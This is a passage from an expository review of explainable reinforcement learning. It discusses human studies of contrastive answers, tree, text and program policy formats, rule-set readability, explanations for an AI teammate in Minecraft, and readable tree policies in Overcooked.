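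The wording of the answers suggests why. When the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, the short, contrastive answer was "I did this because I have a spatula." The software had generated an answer to why the robot didn't flip the pancake by throwing it. People may have wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment, and the short answer left out that the first side was ready. In another case, a drone that had agreed to guide a rescuer flew to a charging station. The short answer explained only that the drone couldn't start charging at once because it wasn't at the station yet, and omitted the low battery. People preferred the full answer in both cases. Winikoff recommends letting users state the alternative they have in mind.

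Contrastive answers produced higher trust than full ones, with median ratings of 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone on a five-point scale. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so higher trust was appropriate, but the study included no faulty system and so could not test whether people would also have known when to withhold trust. Winikoff excluded 27 of 131 people because their short and long trust ratings disagreed, which may have affected the result. He expected shorter answers to reduce cognitive load but did not measure it.

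Neither kind of answer produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two situations, people who received full answers were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can lower confidence.

It was also hard for any explanation to show a benefit in this comparison, because everyone first read a description of the situation, which often included the reason for the robot's behavior. In one case, the description included the fact that the robot had no mixer, and the contrastive answer was that the robot had mixed the ingredients by hand because it had no mixer. The group without explanations already had all the information in that answer.

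*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), a study of ship navigation, found a similar difference between obvious and complicated situations. Participants supervised software that proposed manoeuvres to avoid collisions and explained each one by comparing it with alternatives. One participant paid little attention to the explanations in the first scenario because the ship's path on the screen was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could help people react faster in encounters with several ships. The researchers caution that some of the enthusiasm for the explanations may have come from their novelty.

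## Trees, text or programs: the explanation people like and the one that helps them

A contrastive answer is short because it leaves out most of the agent's reasons. Researchers can also keep all the information and change only its form, by drawing a small policy as a decision tree, writing it out in sentences or printing it as a program. XRL researchers often describe tree policies as readable, but *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that the inventors of one such method had not tested its readability on people.

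*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) compared four formats for explaining a simulated self-driving car in a study of 231 people. Participants predicted what the car would do better with a decision tree than with text, but they thought the car would be more useful when a simplified text explained it.

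### One policy in three forms

The car drives on a three-lane highway where all traffic moves in the same direction. Here is an invented policy for it, smaller than the one in the experiment. As a decision tree, it looks like this:

```
Is the car ahead close?
├─ yes: Is the left lane free?
│       ├─ yes: move left and speed up
│       └─ no:  slow down
└─ no:  Is the right lane free?
        ├─ yes: move right
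        └─ no:  keep lane and speed
```

As text:

> If the car ahead is close and the left lane is free, the car moves left and speeds up. If the left lane is not free, it slows down. If the car ahead is not close, the car moves right when the right lane is free. Otherwise it keeps its lane and speed.

As a program:

```
if car_ahead_close:
    if left_lane_free:
        move_left()
        speed_up()
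    else:
        slow_down()
else:
    if right_lane_free:
        move_right()
    else:
        keep_lane_and_speed()
```

Suppose the car ahead is close and another car is in the left lane. The tree, the text and the program all lead to the same action, slowing down. With the tree, a reader follows two branches and can ignore the rest. With the text, they have to notice that the second sentence applies only when the car ahead is close. The program shows this by indentation, which helps only readers who know what indentation means.

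The tree in the experiment had three levels, with seven tests and eight outcomes. Tambwekar and Gombolay also used two versions of the text: a "basic" one that plainly described the tree, and a "modified" one with indentation and simpler wording. All four formats described the car's policy exactly, so any difference between them had to come from the presentation.

The policy itself was the work of a person. In an earlier project, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, asked online workers to fill in a tree for the car and then describe it in their own words, which took 92 words on average. The researchers used such trees as starting points for reinforcement learning. They first softened each yes-or-no test into a number between 0 and 1:

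D = σ(α(p·x − c))

Here x is what the car observes, p weights those observations, c is the threshold, α sets how sharp the test is, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the test is whether the car ahead is more than 20 metres away, the actual distance is 25 metres and α is 0.1, the result is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, so the car gives the "far" branch a weight of 62% and the "close" branch 38%. Training can improve the thresholds and weights step by step because small changes to them slightly change the car's behavior. Afterwards, the software turns the soft tests back into yes-or-no tests. The printed tree matches how the car decides exactly only if the car then drives by these yes-or-no tests.

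For the 2024 experiment, Tambwekar and Gombolay used a tree from the collection people had written. A tree altered by training might contain tests no person would think of, which could make it harder to follow.

### Separating usefulness from usability

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four clips of eight seconds each, chose the car's next actions from five options and rated their confidence. Next, they answered the same four questions again with one of the explanations in front of them. The researchers counted the correct answers and also calculated a score for improvement:

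score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

For each question, δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who is wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and later right with a confidence of 0.8 gains 1.4 points. But someone who is right both times can gain 0.6 points just by raising their confidence from 0.4 to 1. The number of correct answers is therefore easier to interpret.

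No group repeated the questions without an explanation, so the experiment can show which formats helped more than others, but not how much any of them helped compared with just trying again.

To measure perceived usability, the researchers adapted a questionnaire about online government services. Participants rated 16 statements about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, trust and intention to use, such as "This explainable agent would be easy to use". The statements refer to the agent rather than the explanation, so participants may partly have been rating the car. Each participant saw only one format, so when Tambwekar and Gombolay write that people preferred text, they mean that those who saw text gave higher ratings than those who saw another format.

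### Where preference and usefulness parted

The table compares the tree and the program with the modified text. A dash means that the article reports no significant difference.

| | Tree | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, out of 4 | 1.26 more (p < .001) | – |
| Improvement score | 2.52 higher (p < .001) | 1.41 higher (p < .05) |
| Perceived usefulness | lower (p < .05) | lower (p < .001) |
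| Perceived ease of use | – | lower (p < .001) |
| Intention to use | – | lower (p < .05) |
| Trust | – | – |

The tree's lead of 1.26 correct answers (95% confidence interval roughly 0.5 to 2.0) is large for a test with four questions. The tree also led the basic text by 1.14 answers (p < .01). Modifying the text to make it easier to understand therefore did not measurably improve people's predictions.

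The conflict between preference and usefulness is narrower than the article's abstract suggests. People found the tree about as easy to use as either text and rated it lower than the modified text only for usefulness, whereas the abstract presents text as significantly more usable in general. The p < .001 that the discussion gives for the higher usefulness of text comes from the comparison with the program. The researchers also transformed the usefulness ratings before analysing them, so the estimated difference of 29.1 is not in points on the rating scale.

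Some participants without programming experience found the program confusing, and one called it "functionally useless". Yet people who saw it improved more than people who saw the modified text, at least on the score that includes confidence. A developer who chose a format by its ratings would have picked the modified text, even though the tree did best on predictions.

A user study in *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to people without technical training, suggests why a tree might help more than people think. Many participants looked only at the branch that applied to their own case, which is all they would need to make a single prediction. One called the tree the most logical explanation, but another objected that it was not natural language and would be harder to explain to their family. People may value an explanation partly because they could repeat it to someone else, which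 a prediction test doesn't measure.

### Programming experience and a crash

Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer-science experience, or about 12 per format. Participants rated text as more useful than the program, but the gap was smaller among those with more experience.

The result for predictions is harder to interpret. According to the 2021 paper, which had already reported this experiment, people with little computer-science experience predicted significantly better with the modified text than with the tree, by 2.16 points on the improvement score (p < .001). This seems to contradict the tree's overall lead of 2.52 points, because about 80% of participants had no such experience. For both figures to be right, the other 20% would have needed to score about 21 points higher with the tree, but the largest possible difference is 16.

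The 2024 article describes the same figure as a difference in "relative" scores, which probably means that the tree's advantage was smaller for people with less experience, not that they did better with text. If so, the result is some evidence that experience matters, but not a reason to give novices the text. The researchers relied on people's own ratings of their experience and recommend a short competency quiz in future studies.

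The one-minute opening video ended with the car either reaching a finish line or crashing into another car. Both versions showed the same policy. People who had seen the car succeed had a more positive attitude towards it (p < .05), but they did not rate it as more useful or easier to use, or predict its behaviour any better. According to the abstract, the crash was a factor in both "the perception and usefulness" of explanations, which overstates this result. The ending's effect on trust is unclear because the ratings did not meet the assumptions of the main statistical test. No explanation format significantly changed people's trust.

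### What makes an explanation concise

One participant complained that the modified text used separate sentences for left and right when one would have been enough. Combining them would have shortened the text but wouldn't obviously have made it easier to use. An explanation can be long because it has many rules, has long rules, or repeats the same terms. It can also be short but full of new concepts.

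In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) varied these properties one at a time, using sets of written rules rather than RL agents. The rules supposedly came from a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants saw the rules, a recommendation and some facts about an alien, then judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

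To see what the researchers meant by a new concept, consider this pair of rules, adapted from one of their examples:

- "Windy" means coughing or checking the news.
- If it is the weekend and windy, recommend fruit and grains.

The same content can be written as one rule without the new concept: "If it is the weekend and the alien is coughing or checking the news, recommend fruit and grains." The researchers expected people to work faster with the named concept, but people were slower with it.

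Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the experiment with two more tasks. In one, participants had to work out a suitable recommendation themselves, which resembles predicting an agent. In the other, they had to decide whether a recommendation would still be right or wrong if one fact changed. The table shows the estimated change in response time, in seconds, with the meal version before the medicine version:

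| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8, +3.3 | +1.0, +1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | +1.3, +1.7 | +1.6, +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +8.4, +4.6 | +5.9, +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the input terms | +2.4, +2.1 | +0.9, +1.9 |
| Leaving the concepts unnamed | −15.3, −11.8 | −7.9, −13.0 |

In both studies, going from one new concept to five added between 18 and 34 seconds. Going from 2 lines to 10 added nearly half a minute in the 2018 study but less than 10 seconds in the 2019 study. Each repetition added at most 2.4 seconds, and the effect of repetition was not significant in the later study. Lage and colleagues point out that developers of rule-based systems have worked hard to avoid overlap between rules, and suggest that they concentrate on length and new concepts instead.

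The named concepts had a disadvantage in these experiments, because each appeared only a couple of times and participants needed every one of them to reach the answer. A name might well save time if it replaced a long condition in twenty rules, or if people already knew it.

People were mostly less satisfied when they took longer to respond. In the 2018 study, each extra line lowered their ratings by about 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. In the 2019 study, people rated difficulty from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard), and each new concept raised the rating by about 0.2 points. Lage and colleagues caution that online workers may have disliked the slower explanations because finishing faster earns them more per hour.

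Accuracy hardly changed. In the medicine version of the 2018 study, participants made slightly more errors with longer rule sets and slightly fewer with additional concepts, perhaps because the concepts made them read more carefully. The 2019 study found that no change to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded those who failed the practice questions. Only 367 of the later study's 900 participants remained in the analysis. The results therefore describe people who can already follow such rules and have time to do so. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit, the changes that slowed participants down would cause errors instead.

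### What carries over to agents

A decision tree can be rewritten as a set of rules, one for each outcome. The small highway tree becomes four rules, such as "if the car ahead is close and the left lane is free, move left and speed up". New concepts would therefore probably slow down people reading a tree policy too. For example, a developer could define "boxed in" as having a close car ahead and no free lane, but anyone who forgot the definition would have to look it up. In the later study, a new concept added 6 seconds, in which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 180 metres.

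The exact times won't apply to reinforcement-learning agents, because choosing an alien's meal is a single decision, whereas an agent's action affects what it can do next. Participants could also finish reading before anything happened, but someone playing alongside an agent may not have time to, whether they see its decision tree during play, as in a Minecraft experiment, or can edit the tree, as in an Overcooked experiment.

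The finding about what-if questions probably does carry over. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer, and made more mistakes, when deciding whether a change would affect the answer than when working out a recommendation. A good contrastive explanation does this reasoning for readers, who would have to do it themselves with a complete list of rules. That may help them more than the shorter length does.

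The researchers' pilot studies are also consistent with the highway results. Narayanan and colleagues found that people followed the rules more easily when they were written as a list than as paragraphs.

### Brevity against completeness

A shorter explanation may leave out information that people need. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) compared two ways of summarising what a team of agents does. The simpler one showed each agent's most likely sequence of tasks separately. Suppose two robots each take the lift 40% of the time, the ramp 30% and the stairs 30%, but never share the lift. The separate summaries would show both robots taking the lift, which never happens. In a study of 20 people, summaries that included the coordination between agents helped people answer questions about it. Narayanan and colleagues also cite earlier work on a recommendation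 system, where complete explanations were important for building an accurate mental model.

However, an explanation doesn't inform people if they can't process it. In the tank game, people with both reward bars and saliency maps ran out of time more often than the other groups. More detail can also make people too trusting. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short ones prevented this but reduced trust.

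However, complaints are weak evidence that people can't process an explanation. Participants in the highway task complained about the program but still improved more than those given the friendlier text. Developers who shorten an explanation because people dislike it may remove information that people were using.

The experiments on rule sets don't settle the matter. Every set contained all the information participants needed, so the experiments measured the burden of reading more but not what people lose by reading less. The highway experiment also kept the content constant, and its main lesson is that developers should try a better layout before cutting content.

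A tree offers a fairly precise way to shorten an explanation when that is necessary. Lage and colleagues ask whether it is more urgent to reduce the total number of tests in a tree or the number on each path. A complete tree with 3 levels has 7 tests, of which any one decision uses 3. With 10 levels, it has 1,023 tests, of which a decision uses 10. A display could show the path that the agent has just taken and keep the rest available on request. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea to video by letting users ask for clips of particular kinds of behavior.

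How much of the tree to show depends on what the person needs it for. A passenger who wants to know why the car is slowing down needs only the path that led to that decision. An engineer who has to approve the car needs the whole tree, because a dangerous rule may be on a branch the car has not yet taken.

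## Building a house with an AI teammate in Minecraft: help for novices, distraction for experts

A person working alongside an agent has to read its explanations while both keep working, so an explanation speeds up the work only if it saves more time than it takes. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. The study first measured what people learned from explanations while watching the game, then timed people who built a house with a computer-controlled robot.

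The paper's argument for explanation is based on how teams work. People who have practised together share a mental model of the job, which means they expect the same plan and know who will do what. Members of an ad hoc team have never worked together. A person teamed with a robot in this way could learn its habits by watching it constantly, but would get little else done. An explanation is meant to provide the same knowledge sooner.

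### Perceiving, comprehending, projecting

Situation awareness is a person's up-to-date knowledge of what is going on around them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs in the field, uses a definition that Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, proposed in 1988. It has three levels. Suppose a player is building a wall while the robot gathers materials:

- Perception: the player notices that the robot is chopping birch and that their shared chest holds six pieces of wood.
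- Comprehension: the player understands that the robot is chopping because the chest is short of wood.
- Projection: the player foresees that the robot will switch to stone once the chest holds more than ten pieces, and so leaves the stone to the robot.

Sanneman and Shah matched each level with a type of explanation. In their scheme, as described in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), people need to know what the system decided, why, and what it will decide in the next similar situation.

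Researchers often measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed with flight simulations. They stop the simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, hide the displays and ask factual questions about each level of awareness. In the example, they might ask how much wood is in the chest, whether the robot takes that amount into account, and what it will do next. They then compare the answers with the true state of the game.

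Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) examined 14 systematic reviews in *Measuring Situation Awareness* and consider SAGAT the best method currently available. It detected the expected difference in awareness 85.5% of the time across 152 studies, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used it as intended. People's own ratings of their awareness mostly did not correlate with SAGAT scores, perhaps because these ratings reflect confidence and workload instead. Some critics object to dividing awareness into three levels, arguing that perception, comprehension and projection are intertwined because what people expect to happen guides what they look for.

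The reviews also differ on whether the interruptions harm performance. Paleja and colleagues thought the interruptions might, so they tested awareness and teamwork in separate studies with different tasks.

### A robot that gathers but does not build

The house had four levels and needed nearly 90 blocks, doors, stairs and pieces of fence. Only the human could build it. The robot could chop two kinds of wood, mine two kinds of stone, and make tools, sticks and planks, and it put its surplus into the chest. The two could not talk to each other, but a window on the player's screen showed the game from the robot's point of view.

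The robot used one decision tree to infer what the human was doing and another to choose its own next task. The tree for choosing tasks changed as the building went through five phases. Each tree had two levels of tests and four outcomes. Here is an invented one of the same size:

```
Is the human chopping wood?
├─ yes: Does the robot have a pickaxe?
│       ├─ yes: mine cobblestone
│       └─ no:  craft a pickaxe
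└─ no:  Does the chest hold more than 10 pieces of wood?
        ├─ yes: mine cobblestone
        └─ no:  chop birch wood
```

Suppose the human is building and the chest holds six pieces of wood. The simpler explanation, the status phrase, would show the player "Human is Building" and "Chop Birch Wood", while the tree explanation would show both trees in full, with the active path highlighted. The tree above also covers situations that have not yet occurred. For example, a player who wants cobblestone can see that if they chop wood, the robot will mine cobblestone, provided it has a pickaxe.

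### What people learned by watching

In the first study, 48 people each watched about ten minutes of play with no explanation, ten with status phrases and ten with trees, in random order. The researchers stopped the game every two minutes and asked multiple-choice questions about each level of awareness. The table compares each type of explanation with no explanation, and a dash means the researchers report no significant difference.

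| Level | Status phrase | Decision tree | Overall test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | – | – | – |
| Comprehension | better (p < .05) | better (p < .001) | χ²(2) = 34.2, p < .001 |
| Projection | – | better (p < .05) | F(2, 94) = 4.01, p < .05 |

The tree also improved comprehension significantly more than the status phrase did (p < .05). The type of explanation had a modest effect on projection, accounting for about 8% of the variation in scores that remained after allowing for differences between people, by a standard calculation from the F-value.

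Paleja and colleagues conclude from the perception scores that seeing both players' screens is enough to perceive what is going on, but the status phrases could do little to raise those scores. Only two of the 12 perception questions were about what the human or the robot was doing, which the phrases gave directly. The other ten were about quantities, such as the number of planks on the house, which the phrases did not include.

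The comprehension questions were about which tasks the robot could do under its current strategy and which facts it took into account. This favoured people who saw the explanations, because they could read both off the tree. High scores show that people took in and remembered what was on the display. The projection questions required more reasoning, such as working out how to get the robot to chop wood, so the smaller improvement on them is better evidence of a useful mental model.

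The regular two-minute stops also departed from the usual method, because viewers could learn when to expect questions. This applied equally to all three conditions, so it probably doesn't account for the differences between them. A more serious limitation is that the viewers could only watch.

### Who finished the house sooner

Thirty people aged 18 to 23, all of whom had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, took part in the second study. Each person first built the house alone, with the robot standing idle, and then built it three times with the robot's help. The robot gave no explanation in one of these builds, status phrases in another and trees in another, in random order. The researchers told participants they would meet three different robots, though all three ran the same program.

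Fifteen participants saw explanations that covered only how the robot chose its own task. The other 15 saw the fuller policy, which also included how the robot inferred what they were doing.

People who had built quickly alone also tended to build quickly with the robot (F(1, 26) = 23.5, p < .001). The solo times formed two clusters, so the researchers divided the participants into 17 "experts" and 13 "novices". The label "novice" is a little misleading, because these players were slower builders but all knew the game's controls and had passed a tutorial.

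The explanations affected the novices' building times (F(2, 22) = 4.67, p < .05). The table shows the individual comparisons, with a dash where the researchers give no separate result.

| Comparison | 13 novices | 17 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Status phrases against no explanation | faster (p < .05) | – |
| Trees against no explanation | no significant benefit | – |
| Either explanation against none | – | slower (t(33) = 2.09, p < .05) |
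| Fuller policy against the robot's own choices only | no significant difference | slower (F(1, 15) = 5.27, p < .05) |

Novices were also significantly faster with status phrases than with trees (p < .05), even though the trees had taught viewers the most.

The researchers combined the two types of explanation for the experts, so we can't tell whether a short phrase was enough to slow them down or whether the trees caused most of the delay. They also compared the fuller policy with the narrower one using different people for each, 17 in all, so a few unusually fast or slow builders could have affected the result.

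### The price of looking at the display

Paleja and colleagues attribute these results to the attention it takes to read about the robot's policy. They had adjusted the robot in a pilot study to make it highly cooperative, so experienced players could probably guess what it would do. These players learned little from reading about its policy, and they could have spent that time building.

Here is an invented example of how this could produce the pattern in the experiment. Suppose a player looks at the display 20 times during a build, and each look takes 3 seconds to read a status phrase or 8 seconds to read a tree. Suppose also that a novice loses 40 seconds each time they fetch something the robot is already bringing, and an expert loses 20.

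| | Needless trips avoided | Time saved | Time spent reading | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, phrases | 3 | 120 s | 60 s | 60 s faster |
| Novice, trees | 4 | 160 s | 160 s | none |
| Expert, phrases | 1 | 20 s | 60 s | 40 s slower |
| Expert, trees | 1 | 20 s | 160 s | 140 s slower |

In this example, the trees teach the novice more than the phrases do, but the extra knowledge costs as much time as it saves.

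This account is plausible, but the researchers inferred the burden of reading from the building times. They did not measure how long anyone spent reading, and ratings on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the explanations or between the two amounts of policy information. With 30 people, the questionnaire could have missed a modest difference in workload. The abstract describes novices as "susceptible to cognitive overhead (p < 0.05)", but the significant result behind this is that novices built more slowly with trees than with phrases.

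The experts may have slowed down for other reasons. Participants were free to test how the robot reacted to them, and the tree shows a player how to influence the robot. An expert who chopped wood just to get the robot to fetch stone would lose building time even if reading the tree took no time. Experts also used each display for only one house, and with more practice they might have learned to read it at a glance or ignore it.

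Another possible reason for the novices' improvement is that the phrases may have saved them from watching the robot's window, without helping them understand the robot better. The window already showed what the robot was doing, but people can take in "Chop Birch Wood" faster than a moving picture. Eye tracking would help distinguish these possibilities, because it would show how long players looked at the explanations, the robot's window and their own work.

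The researchers also did not measure situation awareness during the building. They labelled the second study's conditions by the levels of awareness each explanation had produced in the first, which assumes that busy players absorbed as much as idle viewers. A faster build doesn't confirm this assumption, and Moens and colleagues warn against using performance as a stand-in for awareness because other factors affect the relationship between them.

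### Explanations during other kinds of live work

Explanations do not always add to experts' effort. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested software that suggests how to change aircraft routes to prevent conflicts. The software uses a search algorithm rather than a learned policy. Eleven experienced controllers and ten students saw its suggestions either alone or with a heatmap of safe and dangerous alternatives. An index of mental workload based on brain activity was lower with the heatmap (p = .034), and the researchers found no sign that this effect differed between experts and students (p = .939).

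Yet in interviews, the experts preferred the suggestions without the heatmap. They worried that it would clutter the screen and hide critical information, and the controllers considered such explanations more useful for training and planning than for live control. The measured reduction in workload was small and came from one scenario per condition, but the study still gives reason to doubt that explanations always make experts work harder. A map of safe routes may spare a controller some of the work of checking a suggestion, whereas the Minecraft trees gave experts more to read.

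One way to limit the distraction is to let people ask for explanations. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts could ask but seldom did, mainly because of time pressure. They asked most often when the agent disagreed with their initial decision. When the agent worked very fast, they felt overwhelmed and thought they learned more from watching it than from reading its explanations.

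But waiting for people to ask also has a drawback. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (2021), Chiou, Demir and colleagues ran a simulated search-and-rescue mission in Minecraft, with a member of the research team playing the robot. Some participants were implicitly trained to ask the robot for information. They communicated more than participants whose robot automatically explained any departure from the plan, but this did not improve the team's performance or shared awareness. Teams did best when the robot volunteered a moderate amount of explanation.

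These findings suggest that the system should offer an explanation only when something unexpected happens. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, similarly recommends explaining when the system's confidence is low, the situation is complex or an action is risky. It also notes that teams often prefer an AI that does not explain continuously while they work. In the house-building study, the trees were on the screen throughout the build, including long stretches when the robot was doing what an experienced player would expect.

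### Higher ratings for the same robot

Experts were slower with the robot that explained itself, but their ratings were similar to those of novices, so Paleja and colleagues combined the two groups. Compared with the robot that gave no explanation, participants rated the robot that explained itself with trees as more intelligent (p < .01 in the article, p < .05 in its supplement) and a better teammate (p < .05). They also felt closer to it (p < .01) and reported a better working relationship with it (p < .05). The robot that used status phrases scored significantly higher than the one without explanations only on closeness (p < .05).

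The three robots ran the same program, so the one with trees was not more intelligent. Its behaviour could vary with the player's actions, but the obvious difference was the display. Participants believed they were meeting three different robots, so they could easily take a more informative display as a sign of a better robot. However, they did not rate the robot with trees as significantly more likeable or feel that it contributed more to the team.

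Trust rose only among the 15 people whose explanations covered just the robot's own choices (F(2, 28) = 3.55, p < .05). They trusted the robot with trees more than the one without explanations (p < .05). The researchers go beyond this result when they write in the discussion that all users found the tree-explaining robot more trustworthy. They do not report a test of whether the effect on trust differed between the two groups, so it is unclear whether the additional tree prevented trust from rising or the rise in the group without it was due to chance.

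The study can't show whether the extra trust was justified. The robot was cooperative, so people may have trusted it too little without an explanation. But the three robots were equally reliable, and participants never had to decide whether to rely on a faulty one. As in the highway experiment, the best-rated explanation was not the most helpful. The trees did not make novices significantly faster and may have slowed the experts.

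### Hand-written trees and a late division into groups

The researchers wrote the robot's trees by hand instead of training it with reinforcement learning. The trees were stand-ins for the readable policies that a learning method might produce. Writing them by hand guaranteed that the explanations were faithful, but it also kept the policies small and made the robot behave in ways people would find sensible. A learned policy could need a larger tree with less familiar tests, which would take longer to read. It could also behave in ways that even an expert would not expect, in which case the expert could learn more from an explanation. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether experts would lose or gain time with explanations of a learned policy. The same group later studied learned policies in the cooking game Overcooked.

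The division into novices and experts is a weakness because the researchers decided on it after seeing the data. They did base it on solo building times recorded before anyone saw an explanation, so the explanations could not have affected who was in which group. But they also had other choices, such as whether to combine the two types of explanation and which personal characteristics to adjust for, and each choice makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance. The two significant results for experts correspond to p-values of about .04, which is weak evidence when the analysis was not fixed in advance.

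The researchers also do not report a direct test of whether explanations affected novices and experts differently. The results point in opposite directions, so a difference is plausible, but they come from different comparisons. The benefit for novices was specific to status phrases, while the harm to experts was an average over phrases and trees. In samples this small, only large differences reach significance, so the true effects are probably smaller than the measured ones.

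*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* also suggests that novices may need more guidance from an AI, while experts may benefit more from one that challenges their thinking. The house-building study supports the general idea that the same explanation can help one person and hinder another. To confirm it, researchers would need to recruit people of known skill, choose the comparisons beforehand, and give each person enough practice with an explanation to see whether reading it comes to take less effort.

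## Cooking with an AI teammate in Overcooked: reading the policy, changing it, and hearing it speak

The Minecraft robot followed hand-written trees. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) instead used reinforcement learning to train readable tree policies for a cooking game. They also let some players edit the tree between rounds and then cook with the changed teammate.

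In Overcooked-AI, a research version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, as many times as they can before time runs out. Researchers still use the game to compare AI teammates. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, 73 people cooked with six kinds of agent and rated whether each one adapted to them and whether it got in their way.

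An AI could raise the score just by acting faster than any person. Paleja and colleagues therefore made both cooks move at the same time, so that the score depended more on how well they worked together. They used two kitchens:

- In "Forced Coordination", a barrier separates the cooks, who have to pass each other what they need.
- In "Optional Collaboration", each cook can work alone. But a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50 points and a soup with one ingredient only 30, and the cooks make mixed soups by passing ingredients across a central counter.

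To measure how much cooperation helped in the second kitchen, the researchers wrote two simple strategies and had a pair of programs play each one. The pair that worked separately scored 306, while the pair that shared ingredients scored 408, a third more, even though passing things took extra time.

Learned agents tend to miss this kind of opportunity. In another kitchen, the researchers played with a publicly available agent that had trained with a simulated human partner. When the human player put an onion on the counter for the agent to pick up, the agent stood still for about 80% of the rest of the game, and the team scored 0. When the player gave up on passing and cooked separately, the team scored 40.

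Paleja and colleagues trained the neural-network teammate in the main experiment with Fictitious Co-Play, a method in which an agent practises with many simulated partners of different skill levels. For each kitchen, they trained 32 partners and kept three versions of each, from the start, the middle and the best stage of training, which made 96. About a third of these moved at random. The researchers suspect that an agent with so many useless partners learns to do everything itself.

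### Training a tree that people can read

The readable teammate was a decision tree trained by reinforcement learning. As in the highway study, training relied on soft tests that weight several observations. But here the agent already used yes-or-no questions while it was learning, instead of switching to them afterwards:

1. The software reduces each test to one feature. For example, a test that gives "a pot is full" a weight of 1.8 and "the human holds an onion" a weight of 0.3 becomes a question about the pot alone.
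2. It turns the answer into yes or no, so that the agent follows a single branch.
3. When it adjusts the tree, it calculates the adjustment as if the answer were still soft. A yes-or-no answer usually stays the same when the threshold moves slightly, so it gives no hint about which way to move it.

Each branch ends in a leaf, which gives the probability of each task, such as 80% for "get an onion" and 20% for "place the ingredient on the counter". A player who reads the tree correctly can therefore still be wrong about the next task. Training penalised leaves that spread the probability over many tasks. Trees with one fixed task per leaf would have been easier to read, but they scored lower.

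The researchers also made the tree's inputs and outputs easy to understand. Its inputs are 13 yes-or-no facts about the pots, the counters and what each cook is holding. Its output is a whole task, such as fetching an onion, and a standard path-finding algorithm then moves the cook. The tree can show why the agent went for an onion, but not why it took a route that blocked the player.

Large trees learned better than small ones in the researchers' tests, so they started with 256 leaves and 255 questions, far more than a player could read. They then removed every question that could have only one answer. Here is an invented example:

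```
Is a pot full?
├─ yes: Is a pot full?
│       ├─ yes: get a dish
│       └─ no:  get a tomato
└─ no:  get an onion
```

The agent can never reach "get a tomato", because it gets to the second question only when a pot is full. The software deletes the second question and keeps "get a dish". It also deletes questions whose threshold lies outside the possible range, such as whether a feature that is always 0 or 1 exceeds 1.3. The smaller tree behaves exactly like the larger one, so players saw an accurate account of the policy. Only two leaves remained for Forced Coordination and three for Optional Collaboration, so one question decided the agent's choice in the first kitchen and two did in the second.

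### What the readable policy cost

After training, the researchers tested each policy in 50 simulated games with the kind of partner it had trained with. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Tree | Neural network | Tree as a share of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 | 78% |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 | 58% |

The readable tree therefore scored about a fifth lower than the network in one kitchen and two fifths lower in the other. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, though, because the tree trained with a single partner and the network with 96.

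The hand-written strategies suggest that the problem lies more in training readable policies than in readability itself. They are simple rules that a person can understand, and in Optional Collaboration even the strategy of working separately beat both learned policies. The comparison favors the hand-written strategies somewhat, because each had a partner that followed the same plan. Still, a limit on size can't explain why the tree did so badly, because it had 255 questions when training started and the final policy used only two.

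*SPOT* (2025), a paper on a method for training tree policies, explains that good trees are hard to find because the number of possible trees grows so fast with depth that a program can try them all only in very small cases. With the 13 features of the cooking game, a full tree with two levels of questions has 3 questions and 13³ = 2,197 ways to choose them. A tree with four levels has 15 questions and about 51 quadrillion ways to choose them, not counting the choice of action at each leaf.

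Researchers can also train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its decisions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) fitted trees of 4 to 128 nodes, linear formulas and very small networks to measure how performance trades off against interpretability in each task. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fits a tree and then shortens it step by step. Each cut may change the policy's logic, so the researchers compare successive trees and check how the score changes. Paleja and colleagues' pruning doesn't need this check, but it can't shorten a tree in which every question matters.

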